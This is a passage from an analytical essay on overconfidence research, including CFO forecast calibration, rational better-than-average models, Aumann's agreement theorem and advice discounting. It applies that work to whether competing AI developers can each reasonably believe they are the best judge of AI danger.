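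*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated videos, found almost no overprecision on average, with participants' certainty exceeding their accuracy by about one percentage point. Individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The study asked people how sure they were of each judgment, a method that Moore and Healy criticise because it cannot separate being too sure of an answer from overestimating one's score. The result is still a good reason not to assume that overprecision is universal.

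### The finance chiefs

The most relevant evidence comes from people who help run companies. Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, Duke University asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that the return fell within the range 36.3% of the time.

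The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. The middle 80% of annual returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points, which any of the executives could have looked up, but only 3.4% of them gave a range that wide. Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that the forecasts predicted returns, so foresight doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. To check whether the executives were simply bad with numbers, the researchers also asked how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubles every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who missed by more did not give narrower ranges.

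Ben-David and colleagues describe a later study of Japanese chief executives that also arrived at 36.3%. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues extended the American series to 2017. The ranges had held 31.5% of returns over the whole period, and only 24.0% since 2011. According to *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (2025), finance chiefs become less confident when their forecasts are extreme, but this only partly offsets their overconfidence. The optimists among them still assumed less than half the volatility that stock option prices implied.

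### From a hit rate to the overrating factor k

A hit rate of 36% sounds bad, but it doesn't show directly how far a person overrates his judgment. The overrating factor k does. It is the precision that an actor credits itself with, divided by the precision it has. Since precision is the inverse of variance,

k = (true variance of the error) / (variance the actor believes in)

An actor with k = 1 is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An actor with k above 1 is overprecise.

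Suppose that a finance chief's errors follow a bell curve and average zero. He believes that their standard deviation is b, but it is really t. The middle 80% of a bell curve reaches 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the centre, so his range reaches 1.28b to either side of his forecast. The return falls inside it 36% of the time. The middle 36% of a bell curve reaches only 0.468 standard deviations to either side, so the same distance must also equal 0.468t. Hence

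1.28b = 0.468t, so t/b = 2.74 and k = 2.74² ≈ 7.5

With the unrounded hit rate of 36.3%, k is 7.4, so the finance chief treats his forecast as seven or eight times as precise as it is.

We can check the method against Boutros and colleagues' longer series. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%, so the assumption of unbiased errors holds well for the series as a whole. The hit rate of 31.5% implies a k of 10, and comparing standard deviations gives nearly the same value. The executives' ranges implied an average standard deviation of 5.5%, actual returns had one of 17.1%, and (17.1/5.5)² is 9.7.

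The value of k changes a great deal with the period, however.

| Finance chiefs' forecasts | Returns inside the 80% range | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2011 | 36.3% | 7.4 |
| Calm markets, June 2003 to November 2006 | 59.1% | 2.4 |
| Quarters of 2001 to 2011 with above-median expected volatility | 23.0% | 19 |
| After 2011 | 24.0% | 18 |
| Whole series | 31.5% | 10 |

The figures for parts of the series are rougher, because forecasts that are unbiased over many years can still run too high or too low for a while, and the formula then counts some of that bias as overprecision. Even the main estimate is less certain than 13,300 forecasts would suggest, because all the executives in a given quarter were forecasting the same return, so the study covers only forty overlapping one-year returns. In early 2008, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, none of the 280 executives who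 responded gave a range that contained the coming year's return. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a k from about 3 to 24, which excludes a k of 1.

The assumption of a bell curve is also doubtful. If people only drew the curve too narrowly, ranges at every confidence level should give the same k. But Alpert and Raiffa's even-chance ranges held a third of the answers, which implies a k of about 2.5, while 90% ranges that held less than half of the answers imply a k of about 6 or more. These numbers come from different studies, which might explain the difference, but it would also make sense if very large errors were more common than a bell curve allows. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found this pattern in experts' forecasts from several fields. A k of 7.5 is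 best treated as a reasonable value for worked examples, not as a constant of human judgment.

### From finance chiefs to AI companies

An AI developer with a true precision of 1 and a k of 7.5 would believe its precision was 7.5, close to the 9 that each of the five equally accurate developers believed it had in the earlier example. But overprecision alone does not make anyone feel superior, because a developer that overrated its rivals' precision by the same factor would still rank itself level with them. To conclude that it is the best informed, it must overrate its own precision more than it overrates theirs, and we cannot tell from the finance chiefs' ranges how they rated one another.

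Overprecision can even be useful in a large group. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats overprecise people as relying too much on their own evidence and too little on their prior beliefs. Their individual estimates then vary more, but the average can be closer to the truth. This helps when only the average matters, but not when any one developer can go ahead and the most optimistic estimate decides.

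Ben-David et al. give some reason to doubt that colleagues, committees and boards correct an overconfident finance chief. Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more, and investment rose in the years after such a finance chief took office. The researchers don't claim that the finance chiefs caused this, since a company that already plans to expand may prefer to hire someone bold. The hit rate differed little by company size, at 38.0% for companies with sales above $500 million and 34.2% for smaller ones.

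A developer could also average many employees' estimates, which should cancel out much of their random error if the errors are independent and rarely extreme. But employees of one company share data, tools and often an outlook, so they may all be wrong together, as the 280 executives were in 2008. Cooke adds that when extreme errors are common, averaging more experts' forecasts may never produce a stable answer.

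Some differences favour the developers. The executives answered a short survey, and only 5% to 8% of those invited responded in a typical quarter. They may not have thought hard about their ranges, whereas a developer can spend months testing a model before release. Stock returns are also hard to predict, and a developer's experiments may give it far better evidence than a finance chief has about next year's market. Better evidence raises a developer's true precision, but it lowers k only if the developer's confidence rises by less.

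The comparison looks worst for AI developers on feedback. The finance chiefs found out every year whether their ranges had held, and Boutros and colleagues could track how individuals responded. After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3, when they needed to roughly triple it. By their ninth miss they no longer widened it at all, and those who started out worst calibrated learned the least. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% has much less to learn from, because it should expect to see no catastrophe whether the true chance is 1% or 10%.

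## When every developer can reasonably think it is the best

If five developers each believe they are the best judge of the danger of AI, at least four of them are wrong, but all five may have reasoned correctly. Each may have good evidence in its own favour and be unable to see its rivals' similar evidence. If we assume what they believed before seeing any evidence, we can calculate how often this would happen and how confident all five could be.

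Economists usually assume a common prior, which means that everyone starts from the same probabilities and later differs only because of the evidence they have seen. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, considered two firms deciding whether to enter a new industry in which only the one with more skilled managers would survive. He argued that if the firms have a common prior, they cannot both think that they are more likely to be the more skilled. But he allowed that each firm might have private information, such as knowledge of its own secret projects. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, showed that private information is enough to make his conclusion false.

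### Two firms and a test

In their example, one of two firms is skilled and the other is not, with even odds as to which. Each firm takes a test that the skilled firm always passes and the unskilled firm passes half the time, and sees only its own result. Before the test, a firm has a probability of 1/2 of being skilled and passing, and a probability of 1/4 of being unskilled and passing. If it passes, its credence in being the skilled one (the probability it gives to this) should therefore be

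(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Half the time, the unskilled firm passes too, and each firm then correctly calculates that the odds are two to one that it is the skilled one.

In the other half of the cases, the unskilled firm fails and knows that it is the worse of the two. Averaged over all cases, the skilled firm's credence that it is the better firm is 2/3 and the unskilled firm's is 1/3, which add up to 1, as they should. Camerer's claim holds on average but not in every case.

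The easier the test, the more often both firms pass, and the weaker a pass is as evidence of greater skill. If the skilled firm passes 99% of the time and the unskilled firm 98%, both pass 97% of the time, but each then gives itself only a 0.502 chance of being the more skilled one. Benoît and Dubra proved that 2/3 is the highest credence both firms can reach with a probability of one half, so both can exceed it only with a lower probability.

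The same reasoning applies to large groups. Suppose a third of drivers have a 4/5 chance of causing an accident in their first year, a third have a 2/5 chance, and the rest never cause one. Nobody knows which kind of driver they are. After a year, 60% of drivers have caused no accident. Each of them should think they have a 5/9 chance of being in the safest third, so all of them can reasonably rate themselves above average. The other 40% know they are not in the safest third, and should think they have a 2/3 chance of being in the most dangerous third.

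*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) concludes that data showing most people rate themselves better than average cannot alone show overconfidence. Almost any majority, however large, can reasonably think it more likely than not that they are in the better half. The paper leaves open whether people are overconfident, but argues that surveys like the famous ones about driving can't detect it.

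If people rank themselves by their expected skill, 99% of a population can reasonably place themselves above 99% of it. Suppose that 99% of people are equally good at something, half a percent are terrible and half a percent are brilliant. If a test identifies only the terrible ones, everyone else has a small chance of being brilliant, so their expected skill is slightly above the ordinary level and therefore above the actual skill of nearly everyone.

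### Five developers and a record without catastrophes

Suppose there are five developers, each equally likely to be the single best judge of danger. The best judge always passes some test of judgment, and each of the others passes independently with probability q. A developer that has passed and has seen no other results should assign a probability of 1 / (1 + 4q) to being the best. The probability that all five pass is q⁴.

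| Chance that a weaker developer passes (q) | Credence in being the best after passing | Probability that all five pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.063 |
| 0.90 | 0.217 | 0.656 |
| 0.99 | 0.202 | 0.961 |

With five developers and the same pass rates as in the two-firm example, a developer that passes the test gives itself a 1/3 chance of being the best and each rival a 1/6 chance. It is right to think itself more likely to be the best than any single rival, but it should still think it twice as likely that one of the others is. "We are the best informed" can therefore mean either that no single rival is more likely to be the best or that the developer is probably the best. All five developers can easily reach the first belief. To reach the second, they need a test that weaker developers usually fail.

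A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a developer is the best, because nearly every developer will have one. If the best developer runs no risk of a catastrophe and each of the others runs a 1% risk with every release, a weaker developer still has a 0.904 chance of getting through ten releases without one. Ten clean releases should therefore raise a developer's credence that it is the best only from 0.2 to 0.217.

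The same record would justify a credence above one half only if weaker developers ran a risk of about 13% with every release. But then the probability that four weaker rivals all got through ten releases would be only 0.004. A developer that took its clean record as strong evidence of superior judgment would have to explain why its supposedly reckless rivals have clean records too.

A catastrophe would also be public, so every developer would know whether a rival's system had caused one, whereas a driver sees only her own accident record. Once a developer learns that all four rivals have passed the same test, its credence that it is the best returns to exactly 1/5, because the results are equally likely whichever of the five is best. With the 50% test, its credence falls from 0.333 to 0.286 when it learns that one rival has passed, then to 0.250, 0.222 and finally 0.200 as it learns about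 the others. After that, it can keep a higher figure only by ignoring what it has learned. A longer record helps only slightly, since a developer with twenty clean releases, compared with ten for each rival, could justify a credence of only 0.217.

Private successes are a better basis for the belief. A developer may have correctly predicted how an unreleased model would behave, or caught a dangerous fault that nobody outside heard about. Developers keep much of this secret, so each can know of its own successes without knowing of its rivals'. The credences in the table apply to this situation and already allow for the likelihood that rivals have had successes too. In this model, a developer that mistakenly took its rivals' silence as a sign of failure would be certain that it was the best.

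### How confident all of them can be at once

We can also work out a limit that holds for any kind of evidence. Suppose N developers share a common prior and exactly one of them is the best. Let P be the probability that all N developers each have a credence of at least c that they are the best.

Take any one developer. If its credences are reasonable, then on the occasions when it gives itself c or more, it really is the best at least a fraction c of the time. These occasions include all those on which everyone is so confident, so they have a total probability of at least P. The probability that this developer is both confident and the best is therefore at least cP. The same is true of each of the others. Since only one developer can be the best, these N probabilities add up to at most 1. Hence

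N × cP ≤ 1, so P ≤ 1/(cN)

With five developers and c = 0.5, P is at most 0.4, so at least 60% of the time, one or more of the five must think it is probably not the best.

The true limit is lower, because whenever all five are confident, four of them are wrong. A developer whose credence is at least c must be confident and right at least c/(1 − c) times as often as it is confident and wrong. Adding up over all the developers, the probabilities of being confident and right come to at most 1, and the probabilities of being confident and wrong come to at least (N − 1)P. This gives

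P ≤ (1 − c) / (c(N − 1))

For two firms and a credence of 2/3 the limit is one half, as in Benoît and Dubra's example. For five developers the two limits are:

| Credence each has in being the best (c) | Simple limit, 1/(cN) | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.083 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.028 |

Five developers with independent results would fall far short of these limits. In the earlier table, the probability that all five reached a credence of 0.5 was only 0.004. That probability can reach the limit of 0.25 if their luck is shared. Suppose the test is so hard three-quarters of the time that only the best developer passes, and so easy the rest of the time that all five pass. A developer that passes without knowing which kind of test it took should give itself a 0.5 chance of being the best. AI may have gone through such an easy period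 if its models have so far been too weak to cause a catastrophe.

As c approaches 1, the tighter limit approaches zero, so five equally accurate developers that are each certain of being the most accurate cannot all have reached that certainty by reasoning correctly from a common prior. For lower credences, the limit works more like a significance test. If we found all five developers at 0.5, that could be chance, since it can happen up to a quarter of the time. If we found them all at 0.9, we would have good reason to think that at least one was overplacing itself or that they did not start from the same prior.

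### What would show real overplacement

To show that people overplace themselves, researchers need to know how confident each person is, and preferably how well each then does. A vote or a yes-or-no answer gives too little information. Benoît and Dubra imagine ten people voting on whether to award a prize by a vocabulary test, which the top five would win, or by a fair draw. Nine are native English speakers of ordinary ability, and the tenth is a Haitian who learned English recently. Each of the nine has a 5/9 chance of finishing in the top half, so all nine should vote for the test. If the test were in Haitian Creole, the same nine should vote against it. It therefore doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their rank when most participants in experiments voted to let a word test decide a bonus, or when the result reversed on hard tests.

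A stricter check considers both how high people place themselves and how confident they are. If a fraction x of a group each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, then q times x should not exceed y. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) gives the example of ten people about to take a maths test. If seven of them think they have at least an even chance of coming in the top three, their beliefs imply that an average of at least 3.5 people will finish in the top three, which is impossible. If only six think so, their beliefs could all be reasonable, since those six might have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four might not.

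By this standard, some of Ola Svenson's drivers overplaced themselves, but by less than the usual account suggests. Among his American participants, 46% put themselves in the top fifth for skill. If they meant they had at least an even chance of being there, up to 40% could reasonably have said so, which makes the excess 6 percentage points rather than 26. The Swedish participants' answers about safety are within the limits this standard allows.

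With more data, researchers can apply two stricter checks. If they know how people ranked, they can check whether at least a fraction q of the confident ones finished in the top fraction y. If they have everyone's exact probabilities, they can check whether these average y. For example, people's stated chances of finishing in the top half should average 50%.

### Two experiments on easy quizzes

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, applied all these checks in two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University. They chose easy quizzes to make overplacement likely. They advertised the first experiment as "Test yourself", because earlier research suggested that people who volunteer for a contest of skill are especially keen to bet on themselves.

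In the first experiment, 129 people saw sample questions and then chose between bets before taking a 20-question quiz of maths and logic puzzles. Each bet offered $10 either for a good enough rank or for drawing a blue poker chip from a bag. When the choice was between finishing in the top half and a 50% draw, 74% bet on themselves. That looks overconfident, but reasonable people could do the same. The other two choices could show more:

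| | Top 30% or a 50% draw | Top half or a 60% draw |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on their own rank | 51.9% | 64.3% |
| Most who could reasonably do so | 60% | 83.3% |
| Of those who did, share who achieved the rank | 32.8% | 54.9% |
| Least who should have achieved it | 50% | 60% |

For both bets, the number of people who bet on themselves was within the limits of reasonable self-judgment, but their results were worse than they should have been. Of those who bet on finishing in the top 30%, only 32.8% did, barely more than if they had been picked at random. If participants had judged themselves reasonably, a shortfall this large would have had a probability of less than 1%. The shortfall on the other bet would have had a probability of about 17%, so it could easily have been chance. The introduction to the 2008 version reported no evidence of overconfidence in this experiment. Its theory dealt only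 with how many people were confident, whereas the later version compared their confidence with their results.

In the second experiment, 74 undergraduates took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a longer one. To reward honest answers, the researchers had a computer draw a percentage at random. A student who had stated a higher figure won $10 if she finished in the top half. Otherwise, she entered a lottery with the drawn percentage as her chance of winning. Misstating her chance in either direction could leave her with the worse of the two bets.

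On average, the students gave themselves a 67.2% chance of making the top half, though rounding could explain an average of at most 52%. Of those who gave themselves at least an 80% chance, 58% made it. But the 31 students with a perfect practice score predicted a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them made the top half. The 22 who got four out of five right predicted 69%, but only 41% made it, and the 14 who got three right predicted 68%, but only 36% did. The slightly weaker students were about as confident as the best ones. If the same is true of developers, the best-informed one could be right to trust its own judgment while its rivals are wrong to trust theirs.

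Benoît and colleagues list several reasons for caution about their findings. People may like to bet on themselves because they enjoy being in control or want to look capable. The money at stake was also small. Overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points cost about $3 on average in the first experiment and less than 54 cents in the second. Some participants may not have understood the payment rule, although the share who bet on themselves or stated high chances was similar in the two experiments. Participants may also have misjudged the quiz. If they thought it measured logical ability when scores actually depended mostly on luck, too few of the confident ones would do well even if they knew how logical they were.

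Benoît and colleagues cite four other experiments of this stricter kind. Two found overplacement and two did not, including one by Moore and Healy. They consider it an open question how common overplacement is. The experiments show that real overplacement exists and that researchers can detect it. They show little more than that about AI developers, because the quizzes were easy and judging the danger of a new system is hard.

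The same check on developers would require each company's stated probability that it is the best judge, which companies do not publish, and some later measure of which company was the best judge. For five developers, the stated probabilities should add up to 1 on average over many occasions, though not on every occasion, as in the case where all five passed the 50% test.

### What they should do when they hear one another's claims

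So far, each developer has looked only at its own results. But if developers say how sure they are of their own judgment, their rivals can learn from that too. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

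To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that firm A gives a probability of p to the claim that it is more skilled than firm B, and that B gives the same claim a probability of r. In some situations consistent with this common knowledge, A has passed a hard test, and in others it has a good forecasting record, but in every one its evidence leads it to p. An outsider with the same prior who knew only that one of these situations was the real one would therefore also arrive at p. By the same reasoning about B, the outsider would arrive at r. The outsider can't give the same claim two different probabilities on the same evidence, so p and r are equal.

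In the two-firm example, both firms have passed the test and each gives itself 2/3. If A announces its figure, B can work out that A has passed. If B announces its figure too, both firms lower their credence to 1/2. Neither has to reveal the test or explain its reasoning. If five developers had all taken the 50% test and announced a credence of 1/3, they would all end up at 1/5. So a developer that reasonably believes it is the best should stop believing this once equally reasonable rivals honestly tell it that they believe the same of themselves.

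In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) review later work by other theorists that relaxed Aumann's assumptions. The two people need not be perfectly logical or completely sure that the other is sincere. If their doubt is small, their probabilities can differ only slightly. One of their examples is a company with many irrational employees and a chief executive who seeks the truth. If the chief executive corrects for the employees' biases before making official statements, the company should not knowingly keep disagreeing with other companies run the same way.

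They also describe a sign that two people are not weighing each other's opinions properly, which is that one can predict in which direction the other will next differ from them. Such predictions are easy in real arguments. If Mary has just said that a car is three years old and John thought it was six, she can safely bet that his next estimate will be above three. A developer's staff could make the same kind of prediction about a rival. If they can count on the rival to keep rating its own judgment above theirs, whatever they tell it, then it is probably giving their opinion too little weight. The rival's staff may be able to make the same prediction about them.

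### Does lasting disagreement mean self-deception?

Cowen and Hanson try to explain why disagreements usually last even when both sides know about them. Most people don't think they are lying when they argue. Ignorance of Aumann's theorem doesn't seem to be the reason, since academics who accept it still disagree, even with one another. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people start out believing they reason better than others, whatever the evidence. Yet people object when others do this. For instance, they complain about a manager who relies on his own judgment in an important engineering decision when his subordinates seem better qualified. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it results mainly from breaking standards that one expects others to keep. People are mostly unaware that they do this, so the dishonesty involves self-deception.

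By this account, a developer cannot escape the problem by accusing its rivals of self-deception, because they can say the same of it. Cowen and Hanson argue that people free of self-deception must be very rare. If only one in ten thousand of two billion people were free of it, and everyone had a hundred long conversations, there should be about a thousand pairs who no longer had disagreements of this kind. They know of none, apart from followers of cults and the like. This is weak evidence, because two economists are unlikely to hear of every such pair, but it gives executives some reason to doubt that their own company is an exception.

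The usual reply is that priors may differ. One developer may start by assuming that AI systems normally turn out as their makers intend, and another that they normally don't. They could study the same test results for years and still disagree without either misreading them. Each would also expect its own forecasts to be more accurate, because it judges accuracy from its own prior. When priors differ in this way, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, and neither do the limits on how often all five developers can be confident. Some theorists even treat priors like tastes, with none more rational than another.

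This reply works only if a developer has some reason to trust its own starting point. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that you have no basis for thinking your beliefs more accurate than other people's unless you have grounds for thinking that the process that gave you your prior tracks the truth better than the processes that gave them theirs. A team whose starting assumptions came from decades of work on dangerous technology may reasonably trust them more than those of a team that has only built websites. If the difference comes from which university someone attended or who first hired them, a team has a much weaker case for keeping its own assumptions.

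A prior is hardest to defend when it would favour whoever held it. An executive may think her company is the best informed, then move to a rival and think the same of that one. She may have moved because of something she learned about the two companies. But if she would have favoured any company that hired her, her opinion is no evidence of which one judges best.

Developers with a common prior can also keep disagreeing. The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions missing from his short statement of the theorem. For instance, it must be common knowledge between the two people what their shared prior is and that they both update on evidence in the standard way. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and update correctly but lack this common knowledge, and they knowingly disagree. He thinks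 an explanation of rational disagreement should leave room for scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors who have debated a case thoroughly and still differ.

A simpler reason for AI companies to keep disagreeing is that they don't fully believe one another's public statements. Suppose that all five developers have passed the 50% test and truthfully say so, but each suspects that a rival that failed would falsely claim success half the time. Each should then lower its credence in being the best from 0.333 to 0.273, rather than to the 0.2 that would be right if it fully trusted the claims. If they thought that every failed rival would claim success, the claims would carry no information and all five could stay at 0.333. Distrust can thus leave each developer thinking it is more likely than any rival to be the best, even though all five have reasoned correctly and told the truth. But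 none could justifiably think that it is probably the best, as it would need to before overruling the other four on the ground that it knows more.

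## Why developers misjudge themselves against rivals

Sound reasoning can lead developers to rate their own judgment above their rivals', but they probably make mistakes too. Psychologists and economists have studied several mistakes that fit an AI company's situation, but mostly in students, so each finding needs an argument for why it would apply to a company.

### Seeing only the outside of a rival

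A developer's staff know which dangerous faults they found before a release, and they remember the arguments about whether to release at all. But all they see of a rival is its research papers, the safety reports it chooses to publish, and the failures that reach the news.

Suppose five developers are equally good at catching dangerous faults in their models, and each has caught 18 of its last 20. Each developer knows that its own miss rate is 10%, but it has seen only the two faults that each rival missed. If it assumed that each rival had also faced about 20 faults, it would estimate that the rival had caught about 18. But if it imagines that each rival caught only 9, it will put the rival's miss rate at 2 in 11, or 18%, and think itself nearly twice as reliable as four companies that are just as good.

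People deciding whether to enter a market also seem to neglect their rivals. Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which entrepreneurs gave too much weight to facts about themselves and too little to facts about their competitors.

A developer can also go wrong by starting from the wrong assumption about its rivals. Say that skill at judging danger averages 0 among technology companies, with a standard deviation of 1, and that all five frontier developers have a skill of 2. Each observes its own skill with an error variance of 0.25 and its rivals' with an error variance of 4. If it starts by assuming that everyone is a typical technology company, Bayes' rule gives on average

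own estimated skill = 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

each rival's estimated skill = 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4

As in Moore and Healy's model, each company's estimate of its rivals stays closer to the starting assumption than its estimate of itself. Its mistake is to treat rivals that have reached the frontier as typical companies. If all five had a skill of −2, each would conclude by the same arithmetic that it was worse than its rivals.

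AI developers have commercial and security reasons to keep their work secret, so their limited view of rivals probably has a strong influence on how they judge themselves. It does not always lead them to overrate themselves, because staff also see their own company's near misses and confusion, while a rival's published papers look tidy. Pachocki and Hubinger, for example, had an inside view of the companies they expressed doubts about. A developer ranks itself too high or too low depending on whether its rivals are better at hiding their successes or their failures.

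### Choosing the yardstick

Judging the danger of AI is a vague skill, and people tend to define vague skills by what they are good at. *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) describes an experiment that David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg published in 1989. Participants could define a personal trait by choosing from a list of six, four or two attributes, while a control group got no list. People with shorter lists had a weaker tendency to rate themselves above the median. The tendency was also stronger for a vague trait such as sensitivity than for a clear one such as punctuality.

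In a later study by Dunning and others, participants picked the best examples of intelligence from a list that included vocabulary and logical reasoning. A week later they rated how well each item described them, and they tended to give higher ratings to the ones they had picked. The study doesn't show whether people value a skill because they have it or acquired it because they valued it.

Santos-Pinto and Sobel built a model on the second possibility, in which people reason correctly and still mostly rank themselves high. Each person has a limited budget of effort, spends it on the skills she thinks matter most, and then judges everyone by her own view of what matters. In one version of the model, a person who spends amounts k₁, k₂ and k₃ on three skills has

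ability = w₁√k₁ + w₂√k₂ + w₃√k₃

where the w's are the weights she gives the skills. The square roots mean that further effort on the same skill adds less and less. She does best by spending in proportion to the squares of her weights.

Three AI developers could end up in this position. One specialises in interpretability (working out from a model's internal activity how it arrives at its answers), one in evaluations (tests of what a model can do), and one in security. Each has a budget of 6 and gives its speciality a weight of 2 and the other two skills a weight of 1 each. The squares of these weights are 4, 1 and 1, so each developer spends 4 on its speciality and 1 on each of the others, which gives it skill levels of 2, 1 and 1. By its own weights, the interpretability developer scores 2×2 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 6. By those weights, the evaluations developer scores 2×1 + 1×2 + 1×1 = 5.

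| Developer's speciality | Score by the interpretability developer's weights | By the evaluations developer's weights | By the security developer's weights | By equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Each developer ranks first by its own weights, but all three tie when the weights are equal. A rival's budget would have to be 44% larger for the developer to score the two equally. If the rival's budget were a third larger, it would lead by 4.6 to 4 with equal weights, but the developer would still score itself at 6 and the rival at 5.8.

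Santos-Pinto and Sobel show that the effect grows with the number of skills that might count. Suppose each developer believes that exactly two skills matter and invests only in those. If two developers choose at random from three skills, they choose the same pair one time in three. With six skills, they choose the same pair one time in fifteen, and two times in five they have no skill in common, so each thinks the other has no relevant ability. The dangers of AI range from biological weapons to loss of control over the systems, so many skills might count.

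In the model, a driver who values parking and one who values motorway driving can each be right to think they are the better driver, because they judge by different standards. Developers estimating the danger of a system can't all be right in this way, since one estimate will turn out closer to the truth than the others. If most of the harm from AI came through stolen models, the security specialist would have been right to give security the most weight, and the other two would have ranked themselves too highly.

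Companies might also adjust their standards to suit the strengths they already have. Santos-Pinto and Sobel suggest testing for this by asking basketball players how important height is. Nobody can practise being tall, so if tall players rate height as more important than short ones do, they are fitting the standard to themselves. One could ask AI developers about something equally fixed, such as a company's age. However differences in standards arise, they are likely to be among the stronger causes of misjudgment for AI companies, which have not agreed on the skills that matter and may not find out for years who was right.

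### Giving too little weight to what others think

A developer that ranks itself too high may not correct the mistake by listening to its rivals, because people generally give other people's opinions too little weight, even when they have no reason to think their own are more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much weight people give advice, using 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. The students first answered on their own. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and a randomly drawn answer from an earlier group of students, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. If a student first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, saw an adviser's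 answer of 1830 and settled on 1885, she moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27.

The students in the experiment gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Their advisers were fellow students, so about 0.5 would have been right. If two people's errors are independent and average zero, the best weight on advice is the adviser's precision divided by the sum of both precisions. A weight of 0.27 is therefore correct for someone whose judgment is 2.7 times as precise as the adviser's (0.73/0.27).

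Other experiments have found milder discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, and *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives its average weight as 0.39. That would be appropriate for someone whose own estimates were 1.6 times as precise as the adviser's. People gave more weight to advisers whose description suggested good advice (0.48) than to those whose description suggested poor advice (0.32), but even the former got slightly less than equal weight.

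Discounting advice reduces accuracy less than one might think. If both people's errors are independent and have a variance of 1, an equal average of their estimates has a variance of 0.5, and an average that gives the advice a weight of 0.27 has a variance of 0.61. Yaniv's students would then have got almost four-fifths of the possible benefit. The finding is more worrying as evidence of how people rank themselves, because people who had no reason to think they were better than their advisers acted as if they were.

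Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for anyone else's. Companies have the same limited view of one another. He also found that students who knew more about the questions discounted advice more, and that students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. If companies behave similarly, a developer full of experts would pay little attention to its rivals, and least of all to a rival that strongly disagreed about the danger. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so a rival's public failures could damage its standing for longer than they should.

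Some discounting of rivals' opinions is sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would have earned more by taking more advice, but points out that outside the lab, being too trusting can turn out very badly. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* similarly suggests that people evolved to favour their own beliefs because others may try to mislead them. An AI company has good reason to be wary when a competitor calls a kind of system too dangerous to release, since the competitor may be sincere or may want time to catch up. That possible motive is a reason to doubt the competitor's honesty, but it doesn't make the competitor a worse judge of the danger.

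Learning about these biases may not help much either. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had Stanford students compare themselves with their peers on various personal qualities, then described the better-than-average effect and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Among those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and another 13% said they had been too modest. An executive who reads about overplacement may well think it describes her rivals rather than herself.

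Companies decide in groups, which may make them discount outside opinions even more. In 2012 Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller reported an experiment in which people estimated quantities either alone or in pairs and then saw other people's estimates. The pairs were more confident and revised their estimates less. Thomas Schultze and colleagues replied that pairs should revise less. If a pair's answer is the average of two independent judgments, it has twice the precision of a single outsider's, and the best weight on the outsider is a third instead of a half. Minson and Mueller maintained that the pairs had discounted others' estimates more than this could justify, since they would have been more accurate if they had heeded others as much as individuals did. The staff of a large AI company are in a similar position to the pairs. They have discussed a release for months and reached a shared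 view, so an outsider's objection probably seems like one voice against hundreds. But the staff's judgments are far from independent, so they deserve much less extra weight than their number suggests.

### Who enters and who stays

The people who run AI companies chose to compete, so they are not a random sample of those who could have. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) studied people who choose for themselves whether to compete, to learn whether overconfidence helps explain why so many new businesses fail. Collins cites a study of American manufacturers in which over 60% of new entrants left the market within five years.

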